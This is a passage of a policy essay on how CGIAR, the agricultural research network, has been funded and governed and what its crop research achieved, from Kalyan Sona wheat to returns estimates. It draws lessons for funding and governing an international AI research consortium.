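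The windows were a compromise. A fund with only Window 1 would have ended donors' freedom to choose their own projects, which had attracted them in 1971, and some might have left. With three windows and direct grants still available, donors could join the reform and keep that freedom. According to CGIAR's history, written just after the change, the old problems would return if the first two windows stayed small.

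Pooled contributions have stayed fairly small. The Crawford Fund estimates that only about a third of CGIAR's money goes to the network as a whole or to established initiatives within it. That would be roughly $330 million in 2024 for the purposes that Windows 1 and 2 serve. Window 3 and direct grants account for most of the rest. In 2010, when the CGIAR Fund opened, about 30% of CGIAR's money was unrestricted, so pooling may have stopped the decline in the unrestricted share but has hardly reversed it.

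The twenty-country example suggests why. A donor that moves a dollar from its own project into Window 1 loses control of the dollar and much of the credit for what it funds. The benefit of a better-balanced portfolio goes to everyone, including donors that kept their projects, so each donor would like the others to use Window 1. The fund gave donors a convenient way to pool their money but did not penalize donors that refused.

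The Crawford Fund now wants every donor to give at least 75% of its regular research contribution as general support, either to CGIAR or to a centre. The report's two lead signatories have supported CGIAR for decades and would trust its scientists with the money, but a donor might reasonably trust them less. A project grant lets a government see what it paid for, and the years when the Bank filled funding gaps showed that centres with a guaranteed backer can become careless. Any target for unrestricted money needs to come with another way to stop funding poor work, which depends on how CGIAR is governed.

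### The American withdrawal in 2025

In 2025 the US government dismantled USAID, which had been one of CGIAR's leading funders. The Pulitzer Center's *America's Retreat From Agricultural Science* reports that CIMMYT, the maize and wheat centre in Mexico, lost roughly 40% of its budget, about $80 million, as USAID closed and other donors pulled back. CIMMYT's leaders warned that it might not survive another year without new money. The centre has 1,300 affiliated staff, according to Pulitzer Center reporting.

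Agro & Food Processing's *As US Pulls Back, CIMMYT Urges India to Lead Global Food Security* puts the centre's grant income for 2023 at $135.1 million, of which $80.7 million came from the United States. The American money included $34.7 million from USAID and $40.9 million from the Gates Foundation, a private body that USAID's closure did not affect directly. Unless USAID's grants had grown a great deal since 2023, its closure explains less than half of the $80 million loss, and the retreat of other donors must explain much of the rest.

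From 1992 to 1994, Japan and the World Bank made up most of what the United States and Canada cut. The main difference this time was that many governments were cutting aid at once. SAIFood's *The Future of CGIAR and Public-Private Partnerships* cites a forecast by the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, that aid would fall by 9 to 17% in 2025, with further cuts expected until 2027. Having many donors protects a centre when one of them gives less, but much less so when they all draw on aid budgets that voters want to shrink.

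CIMMYT's director general, Bram Govaerts, asked India to support both the centre and the country's own agricultural research council. He warned that the world could lose its ability to respond to threats such as wheat rust, a fungal disease. The request is nearly the reverse of what happened at IRRI's founding, when the rice-growing countries of Asia left American foundations to pay. India is now far richer and still has much to gain from better wheat, so it is more likely to pay than most countries.

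Elsewhere in CGIAR, people were slow to discuss the danger openly. IFPRI's *Agrifood science in transition* (2025) describes a CGIAR science week in Nairobi in April 2025 where participants worried about falling aid in private but seldom raised it in the main sessions. By June, the subject was on the agenda of the council of funders, according to CGIAR's *Meeting Summary* (2025). In December, CGIAR (2025) was preparing a 2026 and 2027 budget for Windows 1 and 2, so the pooled fund continued after the loss. In June 2026, the Crawford Fund still called the future of CGIAR's budget uncertain.

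### Dues, pledges and the cost of AI

Speed is the strongest argument for funding an AI consortium through voluntary pledges. CGIAR went from an idea at Bellagio to a working group of donors in about two years, and it grew because joining was cheap and donors could easily withdraw.

But an AI laboratory would find a funding shortfall harder to manage. A wheat programme that loses a tenth of its money can plant fewer plots, whereas a laboratory that has ordered chips and signed an electricity contract owes the full bill even if a member fails to pay. The sums are also much larger. CGIAR's donors spent about $11 billion in its first forty years, not adjusted for inflation, while the Centre for Future Generations wants €30–35 billion over three years for its proposed European laboratory.

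Dues fixed by agreement would suit such costs better. CERN's member states pay yearly contributions in proportion to their national incomes, so no member can wait to see what the others give. Dues take longer to negotiate. A government can still leave or not pay, but it has to break a commitment, while a CGIAR donor only has to pledge less the next year.

A consortium can combine compulsory and optional funding, as the European Space Agency does. The agency's members must pay for a basic programme according to national income, and they choose which further missions to join. An AI consortium could use compulsory dues to cover its computers, core staff and security, and let members add money for projects they care about. CGIAR's accounts suggest that each project should also pay its full share of running costs. Otherwise the members who pay for the basics will subsidise projects that others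 chose. CGIAR's experience also suggests agreeing on these rules at the start, since its donors never fully gave up the freedom to choose what they funded once they had it.

Dependence on one payer is a separate danger, and dues don't remove it. If a member that supplies 40% of the budget leaves, the others must each pay two-thirds more to keep the laboratory going, compared with a ninth more if it supplied 10%. McNamara's cap on the Bank's share was sensible, but a cap is hard to apply when one country has most of the money and the technology, as the United States would in a project modelled on Intelsat. Private donors raise the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI, for example, supplied about a fifth of the £27 million in Britain's Alignment Project.

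Another way to keep members paying is to share the results only with those who pay. In the twenty-country example, a country that would lose its 10 cents on every dollar if it stopped paying has a good reason to continue, at least while most others do. CGIAR could hardly have done this, since it existed to help farmers in countries that couldn't pay. An AI consortium could more easily sell access to a model than justify charging for a safety test that everyone needs to run, so the research with the widest benefit would again be the hardest to fund.

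Multi-year commitments would help whether the money comes from dues or pledges. The private backers of the European Future AI Initiative have promised €800 million over five years, a longer term than most of CGIAR's unrestricted pledges. But a laboratory could still lose its funding all at once if every commitment ended in the same year. Staggering the end dates and requiring members to give two or three years' notice before leaving would at least give it time to find another funder before its chips sat idle.

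## How CGIAR is governed

For almost forty years CGIAR was not a legal entity. The centres were, and so were the governments and foundations that funded them, but only a regular meeting connected them. Since 2000 the members have repeatedly tried to create a stronger central authority, but the centres have kept most of their independence.

### The original design

CGIAR's official history lists two founding principles besides the donors' control of their own money and the centres' separate boards. The donors decided by consensus, and a Technical Advisory Committee advised them on research priorities and the quality of the centres' work. The group appointed scientists from rich and poor countries to the committee as individuals rather than as delegates. Donors needed the committee because most of their representatives were not scientists.

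CGIAR made decisions by consensus, without counting votes. By convention, a World Bank vice president chaired the group, set the agenda and declared when it had reached consensus. A few donors could prevent consensus if they objected strongly enough.

In *CGIAR Reform—Why So Difficult?*, McCalla (2014) credits the founders with attracting aid money to long-term research while keeping aid officials from choosing the research or hiring the scientists. CGIAR's informality also made it quick to start.

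CIMMYT's maize breeders made good use of the freedom, taking on two projects that a donor who wanted results within three years would probably not have funded. Derek Byerlee and Greg Edmeades describe the work in a chapter of Curry and Lorek's *Science in the System* (2024). Many tropical maize plants grew over three metres tall and tended to fall over before harvest. The breeders first tried a dwarfing gene, which had worked in wheat and rice, but it introduced other faults. So they selected shorter plants each season instead. After fifteen seasons, the plants were a metre shorter and could yield 60% more at the denser planting that their height allowed. In the 1970s CIMMYT also began selecting maize for drought tolerance, which became a mainstream method there only after 2000.

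Nobody was well placed to stop a programme that had lost its purpose. From 1971 the UN Development Programme paid CIMMYT to breed maize with better protein, spending $64 million (in 2020 dollars) by 1984. By 1975 most nutritionists had concluded that hungry people mainly lacked calories, not protein. Both organisations knew this and carried on. Few farmers grew the maize, partly because it looked like ordinary maize and fetched no higher price. CIMMYT closed the programme in the 1990s, when money was short. Donors revived it for a while after two of its scientists won the World Food Prize in 2000.

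### Why centres were so hard to close

Whole centres were even harder to stop than programmes. In the mid-1980s small research services in eastern and southern Africa told CGIAR's chair that they were overwhelmed by one centre after another seeking attention for its own crop. CIMMYT and IITA, a tropical agriculture institute in Nigeria, overlapped on maize, and three centres overlapped on rice. The chair proposed that all the centres work through one regional African organisation. The centres were hostile to the idea, and a task force settled for asking them to cooperate better.

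The next chair wanted to add ten existing institutes at once, hoping to attract new money for the environment. The advisory committee recommended a single centre for forestry and agroforestry (growing trees on farms). European donors insisted on a traditional forestry institute, while Canada protected ICRAF, the agroforestry body it had helped to create. CGIAR got two centres, and the European donors never provided the extra money they had promised for forestry.

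By then there were 18 centres, and the donors asked the committee how to restructure them. McCalla, who chaired it from 1988 to 1994, describes a draft with three options. One would have cut the 18 centres to ten, and a more radical one would have ended support for three centres and closed the headquarters of two more. Ismail Serageldin, the new CGIAR chair, feared that talk of closures would hurt an appeal for funds, and the donors shelved the plan. The committee shredded all but three copies of its drafts.

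In its first forty years CGIAR merged two pairs of centres and closed one. Merging the two livestock centres took about four years of reviews, task forces and persuasion, because both boards had to agree to dissolve. The centre that closed, ISNAR, had advised national research services. The donors had no power to abolish it, so they used budget pressure until it shut in 2004. A proposed merger of CIMMYT and IRRI failed in 2005 when IRRI's board, whose membership had changed during the talks, rejected it.

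McCalla, who also chaired CIMMYT's board during the merger talks, admits he is not a disinterested observer. But the official history also describes the shelved plan and the donors' rejection of the committee's advice on forestry, and it differs from his account more in tone than in substance.

### Attempts to build a centre of authority

In 1998, a review panel proposed making CGIAR a single corporation with a central board and a full-time chief executive, but the donors refused. Rural 21's *Moving towards One CGIAR* (2021) describes what followed as an "almost perpetual state of reforms".

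The changes of the early 2000s were meant to raise more money and to organise research on subjects such as water, which no centre could cover alone. An executive council of 21 members took over much of the decision-making from the full group. The advisory committee became a Science Council and lost its role in dividing the budget. New "Challenge Programs" brought several institutions together to work on one problem, and the planners hoped these programs would account for half of all CGIAR research within five years.

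They never came close. The water programme raised at least $25 million from a new part of an existing donor's budget, but that funding ended when the donor government changed its priorities, and the programme then competed with the centres for money. The World Bank's own evaluators criticised CGIAR for weakening its scientific committee and for starting the programmes before settling how to fund them. The official history is more favourable, noting that the programmes taught institutions how to run research together.

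The reform of 2008 to 2010 tried to make the centres accountable for results by separating those who did the research from those who paid for it. The centres formed a Consortium, with its own board and chief executive, and the donors ran the pooled fund through a council. The two sides were to sign performance agreements for large research programmes. McCalla, finishing the paper in 2012–13, thought it was too early to judge the reform, but saw that it was adding new boards and offices above 15 centres that each still had a board. The Consortium had no clear legal power over any of the centres. There were also 15 programmes, each led by a centre, and McCalla implied that the matching numbers were no coincidence.

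Having separate central bodies for the centres and the donors proved awkward, so in 2016 a single System Organization replaced the Consortium. A System Council of funders and developing-country representatives set the strategy and divided the pooled money, and a management board supervised the central office. The centres gave up little autonomy, and the founding framework, published by CGIAR, still describes each as an independent legal entity with its own board. Within about three years the funders wanted further consolidation.

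Their next and boldest plan, One CGIAR, was for the centres to act as one organisation with a common strategy and management. The Council "unanimously endorsed" it at a meeting in Chengdu in 2019, as its chair reminded members in *Chair's Summary* (Voegele, 2020). Dissolving a dozen or more legal bodies would have taken years, so the reformers instead asked each centre to give the members of the central board two-thirds of the seats on its own board. The centres would stay legally separate, but the same people could outvote everyone else on every board.

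The two forestry centres and ICRISAT, a dryland crops institute in India, declined. CGIAR's *Approach with respect to non IFA Centers* (2023) records this and also reports that changes to the framework never took effect. The central board and the Council had approved the changes, but two-thirds of the centres also had to consent, and nobody had submitted the changes to them.

In February 2023 the participating centres signed an integration agreement that protected much of the independence One CGIAR had threatened. According to CGIAR's *Terms of Reference ICI Forum* (2024), the partnership is not a merger, directors general remain chief executives of their own centres, and each board owes its full legal duty to its own centre. An outside firm, Morrow Sodali, then reviewed the arrangements. CGIAR's *Update on the implementation of the Integrated Governance Arrangements* (2024) reports that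 the centres and the Council unanimously approved a memorandum on carrying out the firm's recommendations. Agriculture Post's *ICRISAT inks agreement with CGIAR to transform food, land and water systems* reports that ICRISAT later signed the integration agreement. In 2024 the forestry centres, which had merged their operations, agreed to work more closely with the partnership.

The latest change, in June 2026, reversed the 2019 idea. Members of the central board no longer need to sit on every centre's board, because the centres' board chairs now sit on the central board. CGIAR lists 12 of these chairs, alongside six seats for independent members, one of whom must chair the Board. The Board also now appoints its own independent members. Another seat is reserved for the forestry centres, now called the Landscape Alliance, which had not taken it up by the June meeting.

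The centres have a two-thirds majority on the body that oversees their joint work. The Council's chair expects the centres' representatives to act in the interests of the whole partnership, but each still has a legal duty to a centre that competes with the others for money. CGIAR (2026) left some related questions for the new Board to work out, including how to divide responsibilities among the governing bodies.

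### Was the reorganising worth it?

Lynam and colleagues, who were pessimistic about CGIAR's funding, also criticise its structure. They find that reforms came more and more often and fell short of expectations. They blame poor design, but also a real conflict between pooling scientists, which saves money and brings skills together, and developing farming technology that suits particular places. They recommend better science and strong alliances between centres, built around high-impact programmes.

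The Crawford Fund's June 2026 paper more bluntly calls the governance top-heavy, expensive and complicated, and says that the headquarters in southern France costs a great deal without clear benefits to match. It proposes replacing the headquarters with a small coordinating team whose members work from the centres. It also recommends a review of whether to consolidate centres with budgets below $50 million.

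The paper attributes duplication between centres to culture rather than structure, but then attributes that culture to incentives that reward competition. Those incentives come largely from how donors pay, and donors can change that without waiting for scientists to become more collegial. The paper does not estimate how much a smaller headquarters would save.

Those who favour integration point to work that no centre could do alone. In CGIAR's *Chair’s Summary* (2026), Renaud Seligmann, who chairs the Council, suggests that the DNA of the seed banks' 700,000 samples could be sequenced, and that AI could then search the whole collection for traits such as drought resistance. This is a good argument for common data standards and shared equipment, but a weaker one for letting a central office run a rice-breeding programme. The two camps disagree less than they seem to, since the Crawford Fund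 would also have the central team coordinate data and genetic resources.

Another defence of the reforms is that CGIAR might have declined without them. Jonathan Wadsworth, who headed the fund's office, wrote in the preface to the official history that slow change before 2008 had put CGIAR's future at high risk. Funding doubled between 2001 and 2010, before adjusting for inflation, while CGIAR was constantly reorganising. But food prices soared in 2007 and 2008, and the Gates Foundation became a large donor, so we can't credit the reforms with all of the increase. We also can't know how CGIAR would have done under its old structure.

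### From a pile of rice to five impact areas

IRRI's first director general described the goal as doubling the pile of rice. CGIAR now has five "impact areas", from nutrition to biodiversity. The Crawford Fund counts 13 concepts within them, on top of eight science programmes, three "accelerators" and a programme for spreading results. It complains that such a list gives no basis for deciding how to spend scarce money.

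The agenda narrowed before it widened. IITA and its sister institute in Colombia, CIAT, began by studying whole farming systems, since most poor people lived on small farms that grew several things at once. Donors were so excited by the success of wheat and rice that both institutes soon dropped this work for crop breeding. The agenda later widened to include livestock, food policy, forests, fish and water. Both shifts followed what donors were eager to fund, so "drift" is a slightly misleading word for them.

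Some of the widening was sensible. A new crop variety is not much use to a farmer whose well has run dry, and the original goal didn't cover poverty or the soil. But CGIAR added goals without dropping any. It made decisions by consensus, so adding each donor group's subject was easier than refusing one.

The farmers CGIAR was meant to help had little say in how it was run. Developing countries gained seats slowly, and 13 were members by the mid-1990s, after CGIAR had lowered the price of membership to $500,000. At the Council's meeting in June 2026, 24 voting members took part. Most were donors, including Ireland and Belgium, which had a seat each. In CGIAR's 2024 list, the countries of sub-Saharan Africa shared one seat, although the African Development Bank also had a vote, and China shared one with four of its neighbours. During the One CGIAR reform, IPS's *‘One CGIAR’ with Two Tiers of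 Influence?* (2020) called for a "real restructuring" instead.

Developing countries have had more success in blocking decisions than in setting the agenda. China kept a vegetable research centre out of CGIAR because it was in Taiwan. In 2003 reviewers advised ICRISAT to move its headquarters and most of its work from India to Africa, where the need was greater. India and other developing countries objected, and the headquarters stayed. India had more influence in that dispute than African countries without a headquarters because it hosted the centre.

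### Choices for an AI consortium

Crop research needs many sites because climates and soils differ. An AI laboratory has no such reason to spread its largest training runs across sites, though it could put other teams abroad. CGIAR's centres were hard to merge because each had a board with a legal duty to keep it going, not because they were far apart. An AI consortium could have offices in ten countries and avoid this problem if they all belonged to one legal body that could close any of them.

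Relying on a single main site leaves a consortium exposed to risks in the host country. When civil war drove the West African rice centre out of Côte d'Ivoire, it moved into IITA's buildings in Benin and kept working. But a government that seized an AI laboratory's data centre would have the chips and possibly the only copy of the weights. Keeping a second copy abroad would help, though it would also give thieves another target. The choice of host therefore matters more than it did for crop research, and members should choose the host before the director.

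The effect of a voting rule depends on how much each member pays. Suppose a consortium has ten members, of which one pays 40% of the budget, three pay 12% each and six pay 4% each. If votes are proportional to contributions and a simple majority decides, the largest payer needs the support of only one 12% member to win. If each country has one vote, as at CERN, the six smallest payers can win any vote while paying 24% of the budget, and the largest payer may well decide not to join.

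Requiring both majorities is a reasonable compromise. The largest payer would then need five partners, and the others could overrule it only if at least seven of them agreed. This gives small countries influence without letting them spend others' money freely. The rule also makes deadlock more likely, so it suits budgets and admissions better than daily management.

When CGIAR's members could not agree, the centres carried on with their work, so a rule that let a few donors block decisions ended up protecting every existing programme. Deadlock of this kind usually leads to waste in a crop programme, but the result could be much worse if it allowed a training run to continue after the run had begun to produce a dangerous model.

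An AI consortium could reverse the default, so that work halts when members disagree. Each large training run would stop at agreed points and resume only if the members, or a body they had appointed, approved the next stage. A member with a strong AI company at home might abuse this rule by voting to stop the consortium's model for commercial reasons. Requiring, say, a third of the votes to block a restart would make that harder, while still letting a worried minority stop the run.

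CGIAR also needs a committee to judge its science. The original one had the right kind of members, but centres could afford to ignore its advice once the World Bank stopped filling gaps in the budgets the committee had reviewed. Under CGIAR's charter, the committee's present successor sends a non-voting observer to the Board.

Experts who only advise, such as the two boards in the Centre for Future Generations' design, risk the same decline. An AI consortium could let its scientific panel decide some matters itself, such as whether a model has passed the tests required for the next stage of training. The panel would need access to the model and enough compute to run its own tests, and the laboratory's managers should not choose the panel's members or set its budget. Because the panel could still be wrong, the consortium's members might keep the power to overrule it by a large majority, provided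 they published its objection along with their reasons.

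## How CGIAR's crop research reached farmers

CGIAR's centres rely on national research programmes to get improved seed to farmers. These programmes often cross the centres' plants with local ones, and the country's authorities officially release the best new varieties for seed growers to multiply and sell.

Kalyan Sona, a wheat that Indian farmers took up in the late 1960s, is a good example of how crop research reached them. Its development began a few years before CGIAR was founded, in the Mexican research programme that became CIMMYT.

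### From a cross in Mexico to a field in India

Breeders cross two plants to combine their traits, then grow the offspring for several generations and keep the best. Traditional wheat tends to fall over when farmers give it a lot of fertiliser. A semi-dwarf plant has stiffer straw and turns more of its energy into grain, so it can hold up a heavy crop (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, *Two Blades of Grass*, 2021). In the 1950s Norman Borlaug's team in Mexico, funded by the Rockefeller Foundation, began crossing its wheats with semi-dwarf ones. One of the team's crosses, number 8156, led to the wheat variety Kalyan Sona.

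Borlaug toured India's wheat regions in March 1963, after lobbying by the Indian geneticist M.S. Swaminathan. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the trip, according to *An Eminent Scientist and a Great Humanist*. In October, about 100 kilograms of seed from four Mexican varieties reached the Indian Agricultural Research Institute in New Delhi. Damodaran, in *The Village that Seeded Swaminathan's Green Revolution*, describes the trials at five sites that then compared the Mexican wheats with local varieties. The results were encouraging, and India released two of the Mexican wheats in 1965.

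Both had red grain, but Indian consumers preferred amber wheat for their chapatis. So Indian breeders took Mexican breeding material that still varied from plant to plant and picked out the amber-grained plants. This work produced the varieties Kalyan Sona and Sonalika. Swaminathan recalls in *Combating Hunger and Achieving Food Security* that farmers liked growing both and consumers liked the chapatis.

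The seed had to be planted by people who knew how to grow it. Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation's Agriculture Program in India, 1950s-1960s* reports that when Borlaug returned in 1965, most of the Mexican wheat looked sparse because the scientists had not followed the fertiliser and weeding methods worked out in Mexico. Two scientists who had trained under Borlaug in Mexico had planted the few plots that were thriving. After a critical report from Borlaug, India adopted the methods as well as the seed.

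India then ordered 18,000 tons of wheat seed for a little over $2.5 million, the largest seed purchase in the world until then. At a typical sowing rate of 100 kilograms per hectare, that would be enough to plant 180,000 hectares, between 1 and 2% of India's wheat land. But a hectare that yields three tons produces enough seed to plant thirty more. By 1970 farmers in India, Pakistan, Nepal and Bangladesh had planted nearly 10 million hectares of the new wheats, and by 1977–78 the new wheats covered about twice that area, two-thirds of the four countries' wheat land.

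| Step | Who did the work and decided | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | Borlaug's team in Mexico | Rockefeller Foundation |
| Trials at several sites | Indian scientists | Mainly the Indian government |
| Selection of amber-grained plants | Indian breeders | Mainly the Indian government |
| Official release | Indian authorities | Indian government |
| Seed supply | The government placed the bulk order; seed growers and farmers multiplied seed | Indian government, then farmers |
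| Growing the crop | Farmers | Farmers, with public support for fertiliser and irrigation |

The foundation paid for the first step and some of the travel and training. India paid for most of the rest and could have stopped at any point.

The 1963 shipment was a small, improvised version of the nurseries that CIMMYT now sends out every year. India also made its multi-site trials permanent through national projects for each major crop, which *The National Agricultural Research, Education, and Extension System* credits Swaminathan with organising. The route to farmers is otherwise much the same. *WH 1306* (Bishnoi, Chaurasia and Kumar, 2025) describes a new wheat that breeders at a university in Haryana selected from a CIMMYT nursery received in the winter of 2019–20.

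CIMMYT (2024) counts 85 wheat varieties that India released over the previous decade, 34 of them from its joint work with Indian partners. The other 51 may well have CIMMYT ancestors, but India's breeders clearly do much more than pass on what CIMMYT sends them.

### What the centres added

India would presumably have bred better wheat eventually without help from Mexico, so to judge the centres we need some idea of what would have happened without them. Economists call this a counterfactual.

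In *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century*, Evenson and Gollin (2001) made the first broad attempt to record the release of modern crop varieties in developing countries. They worked with analysts at eight centres, covered 11 food crops between 1965 and 1998, and published a summary in *Science* in 2003. They found more than 8,000 releases from over 400 breeding programmes. These covered about 6,000 distinct varieties, since several countries often released the same one.

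CGIAR centres made the original cross for 36% of the releases. Another 22% came from national crosses with at least one ancestor from a centre, and the remaining 42% had no such ancestor. If each variety counts only once, the centres' own share falls to between 20 and 25%, which is still large for their size. In wheat, they employed about 4% of the developing world's researchers and accounted for little more than 10% of spending, excluding China.

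Scale was probably one reason. Gollin and his co-authors estimate that India's national rice programme made a few dozen crosses a year around 1960, while IRRI averaged over 2,500 in its early years. Most crosses fail, so a breeder who makes fifty times as many is much more likely to find a good one, and other countries needn't repeat the failures.

Evenson and Gollin estimate that breeding material from the centres raised national investment in breeding by 15%, presumably because it made national breeders more productive. One might have expected governments to cut their own breeding instead, since a centre was doing it for them.

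They then used a model of world food markets to simulate 1999 under two different histories. In the first, developing countries got no gains from plant breeding after 1965. Food crops would have cost 35 to 66% more, and 32 to 42 million more young children would have been malnourished. Prices would have risen further if farmers in rich countries had not grown more in response.

In the second history, the centres never existed, but national programmes carried on and achieved roughly 50 to 60% of the actual gains. By this estimate, the centres were responsible for a bit less than half of the Green Revolution's gains.

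The second simulation depends heavily on Evenson and Gollin's assumption that, without the international centres, national programmes would have produced 25 to 50% more varieties than they did. Nobody can observe this, and donors with no international centres to fund might have given national breeders far more money. CGIAR's own impact panel also commissioned the study. The estimate is reasonable, but we can't tell from the data whether the centres' share was 40% or 20%.

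### What earlier varieties did for incomes

Gollin and two other economists later tried a method that depends less on a simulated food market. They used the fact that the centres released their first high-yielding varieties of different crops at different times. Wheat came in 1965, rice and maize in 1966, millet in 1982, sorghum in 1983 and cassava in 1984. A country that happened to grow wheat therefore had access to high-yielding varieties almost twenty years before one that grew cassava.

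They first compared crops within each of 90 developing countries. Before a crop's first release, its yield followed the same trend as the yields of other crops. Ten years after the release, its yield was 9% higher than it would otherwise have been, and after forty years it was 75% higher. This comparison controls for anything that affects all of a country's crops equally, such as a drought or a new road. It would still exaggerate the gain if farmers moved fertiliser from their other crops to the improved ones, because that would have lowered the yields of the crops used for comparison.

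Next they calculated how much each country should have gained, given what it grew in the early 1960s. In simplified form,

predicted yield = sum over crops of (share of output × e^(extra growth per year × years since release)),

where 1 means no change. The extra growth averaged about 1.3% a year for cereals and 0.9% for root crops. With these averages, a country that grew only wheat would have had yields 80% higher by 2010, since e^(0.013 × 45) is about 1.8. One that grew only cassava would have gained 26%, and one that grew equal amounts of both, by value, would have gained 53%. The study estimates a separate rate for each crop, and its average gain across countries is 44%.

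Finally, they checked whether countries with larger predicted gains became richer. Incomes in countries that specialised in wheat, rice and maize grew at about the same rate as elsewhere before 1965, and began to grow faster about ten years later. They estimate that delaying the new varieties by a decade would have left income per person in the developing world 17% lower in 2010.

Better seed had such a large effect partly because higher yields allowed people to leave farming for work that paid more. Families also had fewer children, which raised the working-age share of the population and accounted for about a fifth of the gain.

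The argument's main weakness is that crops aren't distributed randomly around the world. Much of the rice was in East and South-East Asia, where several countries also industrialised rapidly after 1965. The study adjusts for earlier growth and for how many people worked in farming, but these adjustments would not fully remove a separate boost that began in rice-growing countries at about the same time.

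The method also assumes that the spread of the varieties did not depend much on how well a country was run. Otherwise, capable governments could explain both the better harvests and the higher incomes. Gollin and his co-authors recognise the problem but reply that farmers often passed seed to one another and that even strong national programmes relied on material from the centres. Both points are fair, but in India the government ran the trials and bought the seed, so its competence must have mattered.

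The ten-year delay is also a guess, and the paper acknowledges that nobody knows how long other breeders would have taken. The income figure is therefore much better evidence of what a delay would have cost than of how long a delay the centres prevented.

### The ten-to-one return

Supporters of CGIAR most often quote a benefit-cost ratio of ten to one. It comes from *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research*, for which Alston, Pardey and Rao (2020) gathered 115 studies of the returns on the centres' research. They converted as many results as they could to a common measure with a discount rate of 5% a year, which counts a dollar of benefit twenty years from now as 38 cents today.

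In their main dataset of 203 estimates, the median ratio was 9.5, but a few projects with very high returns pulled the mean up to 26.3. Alston and his co-authors compare research to drilling for oil, where a few gushers pay for many dry holes. A donor who funded one project at random could not have counted on a return near ten to one.

Economists also tend to study successes, such as a famous wheat variety, rather than forgotten programmes. Nearly all the estimates of returns are for crops, so we can't assume that CGIAR's work on forests or food policy earned as much.

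To get around this, the report takes nine very successful breeding projects and compares their benefits with the cost of everything CGIAR did. The benefits come to $1,783 billion and the costs to about $60 billion, both in 2016 dollars. National programmes did much of the work, so the report credits CGIAR with only a quarter of the benefits, which gives a benefit-cost ratio of about 7.5. The quarter is a judgement, but CGIAR would have covered all its costs even if it deserved credit for only one-thirtieth of the benefits.

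This is the strongest evidence in the report, because it doesn't require the unstudied projects to have produced anything. It still assumes that the nine studies measured benefits properly. The SoAR Foundation, which campaigns for agricultural research, funded the report, and Gollin was one of the report's reviewers. The main studies of CGIAR's returns come from a small circle of economists who know each other's work well, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

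National research had a median ratio of 8.3, and Alston and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between it and CGIAR research. This doesn't establish that donors would have done as well to give their money to national programmes, because most of the CGIAR estimates cover joint work with those programmes and can't show how either partner would have done alone.

### Why Africa gained later and less

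In the 1970s and 1980s, better varieties added roughly 1% a year to crop production in Asia. Evenson and Gollin estimate that they added only a quarter as much in sub-Saharan Africa. Even in the 1990s, Africa's gain was about half that of other regions.

CGIAR's research took longer to reach farmers in Africa, in large part because of the crops grown there. Scientists in the United States, Europe and Japan had been improving wheat, rice and maize for decades, and CGIAR's centres could start from their best plants. The centres had little to start from in cassava, sorghum and millet, on which many African farmers depend, so breeders had to collect and study local types before they could improve them.

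In the 1960s and 1970s, the centres and national programmes tried to save time by bringing varieties to Africa from Asia and Latin America. African governments released a fair number of them, but farmers planted few apart from wheat, so a count of releases in 1975 would have made the programme look much more successful than it was. More suitable varieties arrived only in the 1980s, from breeding programmes that worked with African plants in African conditions.

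The United States had gone through something similar with hybrid maize. Farmers in Iowa began growing it about twenty years after scientists developed the method. Alabama's farmers waited another twenty, because Iowa's hybrids were no use to them and breeders had to develop new ones for Alabama.

Maize was difficult even for CIMMYT. In their chapter in Curry and Lorek's book, Byerlee and Edmeades report that farmers in one part of highland Mexico had varieties so well suited to their fields that, after more than twenty years of Mexican maize research, scientists could find no improved variety that beat them. Rain-fed maize fields vary much more than irrigated wheat fields do. Many national programmes also lacked the staff to run precise trials, so the centres got poor information about what worked.

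Weak government is another common explanation. Evenson and Gollin accept that it played a part but think the crops and the late start mattered more. They note that African countries had spent as much on farm research and advice as Asian ones, relative to the value of their crops. Gollin and his co-authors cite scattered evidence that adoption in Africa rose as much in the 2000s as in the previous four decades, after suitable varieties had become available. This fits the crop explanation, though some African governments also improved in that decade.

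The delay may have left some farmers worse off. Evenson and Gollin report in *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000* that farmers benefited only where their costs fell by more than prices did. Farmers who sold grain but had no suitable new variety faced lower prices while their costs stayed the same. People who bought their food gained from the lower prices.

### The case against the Green Revolution

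Many critics think the new varieties mainly helped farmers who were already better off. Baranski's dissertation on Indian wheat describes how Borlaug promoted "wide adaptation", the idea that one variety should yield well in many environments. It also describes how Indian farmers adopted the seed as a package with fertiliser and irrigation. Farmers without a well or credit could not use the whole package.

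Evenson and Gollin reply that it is unfair to expect plant breeding to fix the distribution of income, and that poor people in both cities and villages gained from cheaper food. This is a good defence of the programme as a whole, but it doesn't quite answer the criticism, because breeders chose which conditions to breed for. In the 1970s CIMMYT's own maize scientists were already questioning the belief that varieties bred for well-watered, well-fertilised fields would also do best in poor ones.

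Environmental critics point to the use of fertiliser, pesticides and water. In Punjab, for example, farmers have pumped groundwater faster than rain replaces it. Mantell (2003) reports that Evenson and Gollin answered that nobody has described a less damaging way to feed so many more people. Higher yields also spared land. Gollin and colleagues found that countries with larger gains from the new varieties used less land for food crops than they otherwise would have.

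The new varieties may well have done less environmental harm than the alternative, which was to plough up more forest and grassland. But that doesn't help a village whose wells are running dry, and the estimated income gains don't account for environmental damage.

Critics also worry that a few modern varieties replaced many traditional ones, leaving large areas vulnerable to the same disease. CGIAR's seed banks preserve samples of the old varieties, and breeders draw on them when a new disease appears. This is only a partial remedy, because frozen seeds don't keep adapting to their surroundings the way varieties grown in farmers' fields do.

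Another complaint is that the centres get credit for national scientists' work. For example, the Rockefeller Archive Center's history says that India "renamed" a Mexican wheat variety as Kalyan Sona, which leaves out the Indian breeders who selected it. Kohli (1967) wrote to Swaminathan, enclosing a note on how breeders had selected each of India's new dwarf wheats, including S.227, which became Kalyan Sona.

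The studies of CGIAR's returns try to divide the credit between CGIAR and its partners, but readers of the Crawford Fund's more recent claims could easily overlook the partners' share. The Fund says that crop technologies from CGIAR and its partners cover 221 million hectares and are worth $47 billion a year. Dividing that value by CGIAR's budget of about $1 billion gives a ratio of 47 to one, which overstates the return because the budget leaves out what the partners spent.

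### AgriLLM and the CGIAR AI Hub

A farmer with a bag of wheat seed can grow more without asking CIMMYT. An AI model is even easier to copy than wheat, but whoever runs it has to keep paying for computing. The model may also work badly in the farmer's language or lack information about local pests.

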